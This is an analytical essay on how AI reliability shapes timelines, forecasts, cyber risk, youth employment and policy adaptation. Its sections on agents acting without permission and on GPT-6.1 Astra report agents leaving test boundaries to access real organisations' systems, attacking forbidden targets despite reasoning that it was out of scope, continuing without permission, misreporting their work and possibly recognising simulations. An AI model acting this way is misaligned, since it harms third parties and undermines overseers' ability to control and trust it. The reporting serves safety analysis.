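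Taking the most common of several answers from a single model raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). This kind of voting removes arithmetic slips because they differ from one attempt to the next, so the right answer is usually the most common. It doesn't remove misconceptions, such as a false belief about the law, because they appear in every attempt. The paper also cites evidence that voting helps less as models get more accurate.

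METR's results for GPT-5 indicate roughly how much retrying and voting could help in software. The model always failed on about a third of the two-hour tasks and had mixed results on another third. Retrying with a perfect checker would raise its success rate from about half to about two-thirds. Voting would help less, because it works on a task with mixed results only if the right result is the most common one. The tasks the model always failed require a better model, or someone who can divide them into steps that the model can do.

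Some methods improve on simple majority voting. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* proposes examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting them. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. They set the number of votes needed for approval according to how serious each kind of mistake is, which reduced the losses from errors by about 16% compared with a simple majority. That is useful, but far short of the tenfold reduction in errors needed to add a nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

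Developers can also make every kind of checking cheaper by training models to report their own work honestly, which GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessor. If an agent reliably reports that it didn't run the tests, the system can send the work back without paying a reviewer to find out.

These methods can make AI reliable sooner for work with small steps and clear answers, such as copying figures from invoices or translating code. They do little for a legal opinion or a business plan, where nobody can quickly check the answer and several models may make the same mistake.

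### AI research done by AI

AI research is unusual because a failed attempt often wastes little time or money. If agents propose 100 changes to a training method and 95 of them make the model worse, researchers can test them all and keep the other five. Unreliable agents could therefore speed up the work that produces more reliable ones. This works best when changes can be tested quickly, such as changes meant to make a model run faster on the same chips. A new model design may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it is better.

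OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in September needed human intervention. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

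OpenAI's researchers value these agents highly despite the failures. When asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the agents for three months, their median answer was 30%. When asked separately about staff, it was 40%. The answers are hypothetical, but they fit the idea that an agent can fail most of the time and still be very valuable to people who can discard its failures.

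If the odds of success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks keep growing as they did from March to October, agents will succeed on 80% of them around September 2027 and 99% in early 2029. These dates are somewhat later than the faster pace in METR's tests implies, and they rest on two measurements that a company reported about its own product. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released equally detailed data.

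Anthropic's figures are more favorable but harder to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Staff surveyed in spring 2026 estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers in 64% of the company's comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

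These figures don't measure how fast the models themselves are improving. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In a November report, METR estimated that the pace was about twice what it had been. Part of the difference comes from which models are included. The public models alone show little acceleration beyond a single jump at Mythos Preview, and the trend becomes clear only when models that Anthropic uses internally are added. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted some of the key evidence, including the analysis of what might slow progress down.

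### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress could keep accelerating even if companies added no staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

The first number is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this ratio is about 1. The second is the proportion by which research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how many index points better algorithms add. Cunningham and colleagues put this at 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 7 points for each tripling. The product exceeds 1 only if the second number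 is above 1/6.5, so each index point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

They estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, the gain per point is (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

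This is consistent with METR's report. At 9% per point, each unit of progress in algorithms leads to about 0.6 further units, which lead to about 0.35 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 units. So a loop too weak to sustain itself could still more than double the pace in the long run, as long as companies kept adding staff and computing power.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and research needs more than staff time. If half the cost of training goes on a process that AI can't improve, making the other half free only halves the total.

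Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not make AI reliable at ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can check the results. Mathematics and software could then advance very fast while agents still misjudged what a customer wanted. Broad capabilities could follow if the research found, for example, a way for models to learn on the job from a few examples.

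### What each forecast requires of reliability

Forecasters rarely give a date for reliable AI. They forecast milestones, some of which an unreliable system could meet. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has the most detailed forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a date for a superhuman AI researcher. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave his latest estimate in October, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026), a Korean article on scoring AGI forecasts, includes the definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel.

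| Forecaster | Milestone | Reliability it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Moderate, since tests catch many errors | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Moderate, since failed experiments can be discarded | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
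| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests | Fairly low | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, which passes harder tests, including a physical one | Higher | October 2032 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | High | 2028 or 2029 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI, including agents that could work like employees | High | About 2035 |
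| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Very high | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

An automated coder would not have to be highly reliable. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought it would need from three years to one year, so a system that failed at a fifth of year-long projects could qualify.

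Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also estimate the date from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the uplift in August was 1.04, about the lowest figure he considers plausible, the date moves to spring 2030. If Anthropic's staff were right that it was already 4, and it doubles every three and a half months, the date is about May 2027. Forecasters who agree on the method can differ by three years because nobody has measured the starting uplift well.

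Forecasters disagree partly because they define general AI differently. On Metaculus, the forecast date for the harder kind of general AI is four years later than for the easier kind. Lee criticises the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for predicting "AGI 2027" without a definition, which makes the prediction almost impossible to score. Forecasts also treat politics differently. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast how fast AI could advance if only technology limited it, so its dates are earlier than those of someone who expects governments to intervene.

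But people disagree about dates even when their definitions are similar. Hassabis's standard is at least as strict as the Forecasting Research Institute's. He has suggested training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He also lists consistency, memory and learning from experience among the unsolved problems. Yet his date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's. The gap is wider still because the panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

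AI researchers given the same definition of AGI still disagree about whether it exists. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them, defining AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22% said AGI already exists, while 52% said it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the spread suggests that people disagree about what present systems can do, as well as about the future. Whether someone calls a model AGI may depend on whether they look at its best work or its failures.

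The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether trends will continue. In an online discussion of his work on AI and computing power, Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". If he is right, the earliest dates are based on doubling times that are too short. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

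A firm waiting for a dependable agent should be careful with all these dates. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and still be unfit to handle refunds unsupervised, because refunds don't come with tests to check the work. An agent could also handle refunds reliably decades before any system outperforms the best professionals at 90% of office work.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Over the past 18 months, AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd found that what they predicted would happen in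 six months usually took six to 18 months.

Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and models scored 94% by September.

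Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that it would happen far sooner, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, but mathematicians could need several years to confirm the solution.

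Optimists have also made mistakes, by expecting progress too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which it had settled by September. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four were wrong: that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

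*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, did better than most forecasts despite its reputation as extreme. Its authors estimate that AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They admit that its account of mid-2026 was largely wrong about China, which has not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The scenario also underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing.

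The group's forecasts have changed a lot since then. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo forecast an automated coder in late 2029, and by April he had moved the date to mid-2028. In August, Lifland wrote that his old guess of 2030 for a similar milestone looked better than his earlier model's estimate of December 2028. Three months later, after METR's report, he and his colleagues expected an even more advanced system in 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but one that moves by more than a year because of a single, partly redacted report could easily move back.

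The two camps have tended to be wrong about different things. Sceptics and cautious experts mostly underestimated scores on tests, where a model can do well without being reliable. Optimists' clearest failures were their forecasts about radiologists and about agents in the workforce, which needed systems that employers could trust and workplaces that had changed to use them. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on customers and still beat nearly every forecast. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on national output or employment by now.

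## Do disruption and harm wait for reliable AI?

The claim that there will be years to adjust depends on AI doing little harm while it is still unreliable. That is a reasonable assumption where every failure hurts the user. An airline will soon stop using an AI agent that gets one refund in five wrong. But in fraud or computer break-ins, a failed attempt may do the attacker almost no harm, and one success can be enough. A swindler who sends 10,000 messages and fools one recipient in a thousand still has ten victims.

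### When one success is enough

An attacker who can try repeatedly has little reason to wait for a more reliable model. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A refund agent with the same 30% success rate would get ten refunds right in a row about six times in a million. Raising the rate to 90% would increase the refund agent's chance to 35%, but the attacker's would only rise from 97% to almost 100%.

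This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. In practice, a failure may alert a defender, who then blocks the attacker. The table shows the chance of at least one success in up to ten attempts on the same target.

| Success rate per attempt | Failures never end the attack | Each failure has a 10% chance of ending it | Each failure has a 50% chance of ending it |
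|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 27% | 10% |
| 30% | 97% | 80% | 46% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 94% | 75% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 99% | 95% |

Reliability matters much more to an attacker when defenders are watching. But an attacker who can't keep trying one company can try many. With a 30% success rate, an attacker who tried ten companies once each would break into three on average, even if the other seven noticed. Repeated attempts don't help if the model can't find any weakness in the system, just as some agents fail the same task on every run.

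### A simulated attack on a company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what attackers could do with advanced models. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

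Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The simulation makes the attack easier by leaving out active defenders and defensive software, and by not penalizing the model for setting off alerts. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test is therefore better evidence about the risk to a small firm without security staff than about the risk to a bank.

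By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first simulation's 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the completion rate from 30% to 60% would require the success rate per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

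The model was already consistent on narrower tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single system. It succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's set, which AISI estimates would each take an expert at least eight hours. Unreliability offers little protection against that kind of attack. AISI said it was adding active defences to its tests, but by late November its blog listed no results from them.

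Access to these abilities may also spread quickly. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap held, open models would match the April result between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that it can't predict from this comparison whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

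Defenders can use repeated attempts too. Suppose a company's network has 20 weaknesses, and each AI search has a 30% chance of finding each one. After ten independent searches, the company has a 97% chance of having found any particular weakness, but about a 44% chance of having missed at least one. After 20 searches, the chance of having missed any falls below 2%. Cheap, unreliable AI can therefore help defenders who search repeatedly and fix what they find.

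### Agents that acted without permission

Accidents are different because the unreliability causes the harm. A company that runs agents needs every one to stay within its task, so even a low failure rate can be too high.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers, while trying to complete their assignment. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Another OpenAI model accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

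In a similar case, AISI's *Incident Report* says that its own agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation in July. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. According to Cyber Daily, an agent acted outside its task on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* identifies that model as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

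A problem that occurs in 8% of runs is easy to miss in testing. If runs are independent, ten tests would miss it about 43% of the time. The rate should be much lower in ordinary use, where safety filters are on and few people ask an agent to attack anything. But even if it were a hundredth as high, agents would act outside their task in about 820 of every million runs.

According to OpenAI, AISI thinks the agents' instructions may have been partly to blame, because they specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but not exactly how they could use the internet. Clearer instructions would probably help, but AISI's later simulations suggest that they aren't always enough. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets even when its instructions ruled out anything not listed. In some runs, its written reasoning described an action as outside its task, but it took the action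 anyway.

### More capable, but worse at staying within its task

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. But in tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less accurate in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authorised scope or reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

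The persistence that makes an agent useful can also cause these problems. When a weak agent meets an obstacle, it usually gives up, which is annoying but harmless. A more capable and persistent agent looks for another way, sometimes one its user would never have allowed. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

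Greater capability doesn't always make agents worse at following rules. In the Princeton group's airline tests, newer models broke far fewer rules than older ones. OpenAI says in its system card that GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

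AISI's results for the same two models look much worse. In its simulations, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. Such an attack reaches a target through software the target depends on. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

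Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's tasks were ordinary coding work, while AISI asked for cyberattacks and the models chose forbidden targets. A model could also break its limits less often and still do more damage, because completing an attack takes skill as well as an attempt. If Sol tried in 60% of runs and succeeded in about a tenth of those attempts, it would complete an attack in about 6% of all runs. If Astra tried in only 30% but nearly always succeeded, it would complete one in about 29%. These attempt rates are invented, and skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI says that Astra engaged in this kind of attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

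### Where unreliability does limit harm

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if each attempt is cheap and quick and success is easy to recognize. Laboratory biology usually fails all three conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus, which terrorists might one day misuse.

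Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 and could attempt each task as many times as they liked. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

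This was partly because the models often suggested the wrong materials or genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

The models may still have helped. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing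 the core tasks.

The results are also becoming out of date. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks, and none of the 2026 models existed yet. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that advanced AI could do, since a trained user with better tools might get more from the same models.

AI helps beginners far more with biology done on a computer than with physical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security. The models alone often did better than beginners using them. Physical work therefore seems to provide a delay that computer work does not, at least until people learn to use the models better or automated laboratories take over the manual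 steps.

### Young workers

AI can also disrupt employment before it is reliable, especially in entry-level work. An experienced colleague usually checks a junior employee's work, so AI doesn't have to be reliable enough to work unsupervised to do the same job. If it produces a similar draft for much less money and the colleague can check it just as quickly, the firm has less reason to hire the junior.

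There is some evidence that AI is already disrupting employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026 edition) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

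The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. It makes beginners harder to supervise and train, and it is most common in the same office jobs that AI affects. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries up to 2025. When analysed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable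 from zero.

The timing also fits remote work better than AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. According to Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

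Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced this gap only to 15 points, while adjusting for education instead halved it to 9. Adjusting for remote work, education and interest rates together left a gap of 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The education result is hard to interpret, because AI may affect graduates' jobs by replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

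The studies measure different things, and neither settles the question. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hiring up to 2025, while the Stanford researchers measured how many young people had jobs up to June 2026. Remote work and AI could also have acted together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work turned routine junior work into separate digital tasks, which made it easier to hand to AI. The 19% is best treated as a warning sign, and AI could account for a little or a lot of it.

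### Can gradual progress cause sudden job losses?

A small improvement in AI can cause a large change in employment if it makes checking the AI's work no longer worth the cost. In the earlier example, where a check costs $20 and each error does $1,000 of damage, checking is worthwhile only while the error rate is above 2%. If the rate starts at 16% and halves every year, a firm needs its checkers for the three years it takes to reach 2%, but a slight further drop makes them all unnecessary.

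Rising demand can hide automation's effect on employment until AI takes over the last task in a job. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI takes over nine. If the lower price leads customers to buy ten times as much, the firm still needs as many people as before, all doing the tenth task. When AI takes over that task too, the firm needs none of them, even though employment had not fallen until then.

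Two things make such a sudden change less likely. AI mistakes cost some firms more than others, so firms will stop checking at different times. If each error does $10,000 of damage, checking saves money until the error rate falls to 0.2%, which takes more than three years longer if the rate halves annually. Firms can also check only part of the work, as the company in the code-review study did.

A firm also needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. It takes about 150 correct results in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, and about 15,000 to be confident that it is below 0.02%. Gathering this evidence will slow down a small law firm, but a company that handles 1,000 refunds a day could collect 15,000 results in about two weeks. Many such companies buy the same few models, so one new release could make checking no longer worthwhile for many of them within the same few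 months.

The employment gap for young workers has so far grown steadily, by roughly half a percentage point a month (Fortune, 2026). It reached 15% by July 2025, after 32 months, and grew by another four points over the next 11 months. It grew no faster after GPT-5 than before, even though AI capabilities improved faster.

Total employment can also change slowly after a sudden decision. If a firm stops hiring juniors and a quarter of its remaining juniors leave or are promoted each year, it will still have 42% of its original juniors after three years. Its payroll figures would decline gradually, but graduates applying there would find no openings from the first day.

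## Is society adjusting fast enough to use the time?

Graduates who found no openings in 2026 had little chance to prepare for that. A student who began a four-year degree in September 2022 had chosen a subject before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Legislatures, hospitals and employers also make commitments years ahead, so the value of any time before reliable AI arrives depends on how long each adjustment takes and when people start it.

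*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes controlling which AI systems companies build and who can use them from adapting the rest of society so that those systems do less harm. It divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by requiring a second employee to approve access to sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds, and the company can prepare for this by keeping some misleading documents among the real ones. For people who lose their jobs to AI, a remedy could be compensation.

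Adaptation is also a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it into practice, measuring whether it worked, and starting again. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep doing this, and they note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Unlike tobacco, AI changes while governments prepare their response. Epoch's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, if a response takes 20 months to prepare, AI systems will score about 23 points higher than the ones it was designed for, which is almost the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

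### Laws, schools and retraining

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

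The duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, have taken much longer. They cover accuracy, robustness and human oversight, so they are the part of the Act that deals most directly with unreliable AI. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 27 July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed similar duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that firms need in order to comply weren't ready.

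When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the high-risk duties were a year away, and a 16-month postponement meant they were still a year away at the start of December 2026. Firms could have used the extra time to prepare, but a postponement also gives them a reason to wait in case another follows.

| Adjustment | Start | Takes effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
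| EU duties for AI in regulated products | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |
| England's revised school curriculum | Review, July 2024 | September 2028 | 4 years 2 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

The two American laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They were quicker partly because they require less and apply to only a handful of companies, while the EU's high-risk duties apply to thousands of products and their users. A law about how companies manage risk should stay useful longer than one about particular AI abilities, but neither American law helps hospitals or schools adjust to AI.

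Schools change slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. England's government has to write a new curriculum, publishers have to produce materials, and teachers have to learn them. A child who starts secondary school under the new curriculum in 2028 will leave in the mid-2030s. No one can say which skills employers will want by then, so a curriculum built around today's AI tools could be out of date before its first pupils finish.

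Retraining is faster to start but has an uneven record. In a large randomised trial for the US Labor Department, access to publicly funded training didn't raise people's earnings over the following 30 months, although one-to-one help from employment staff did. The trial began enrolling people in late 2011, and the researchers published those results in 2017. If AI changes an occupation within two years, an evaluation this slow will describe a job market that no longer exists. People learn faster on the job, but graduates whom no firm has hired can't learn this way. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, developers took about nine months to get most of the benefit from AI tools.

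Bernardi and colleagues add that delay can make the later stages harder. Large job losses could cause so much anger and instability that a government would struggle to take steps that would have been easy earlier. The employment gap for young workers has grown slowly enough to leave governments time to act before then, but a government that waits for researchers to agree on what caused the gap will start late.

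### The adaptation buffer

Security has less time to adjust than education, because criminals can use a new capability as soon as they get it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the interval between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that interval, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A government might help electricity companies improve their security, for example, or stockpile protective equipment against an engineered virus.

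Toner offers this as an alternative to keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Each new leading model costs more than the one before, but the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly. A capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Inspectors can track enriched uranium because a weapon needs a lot of it. If that amount kept shrinking, as the computing needed for a given AI capability does, they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though they require so much material.

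The length of the buffer depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of this gap, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives others for hacking ability.

| Ability and date of the finding | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
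| General capability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI equates it to 8 points on its index, which would take about seven months at the usual 14 points a year. The estimate depends on which models one compares. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model in Epoch's data to beat that score, came out five months earlier. Developers may also tune open models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at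 hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

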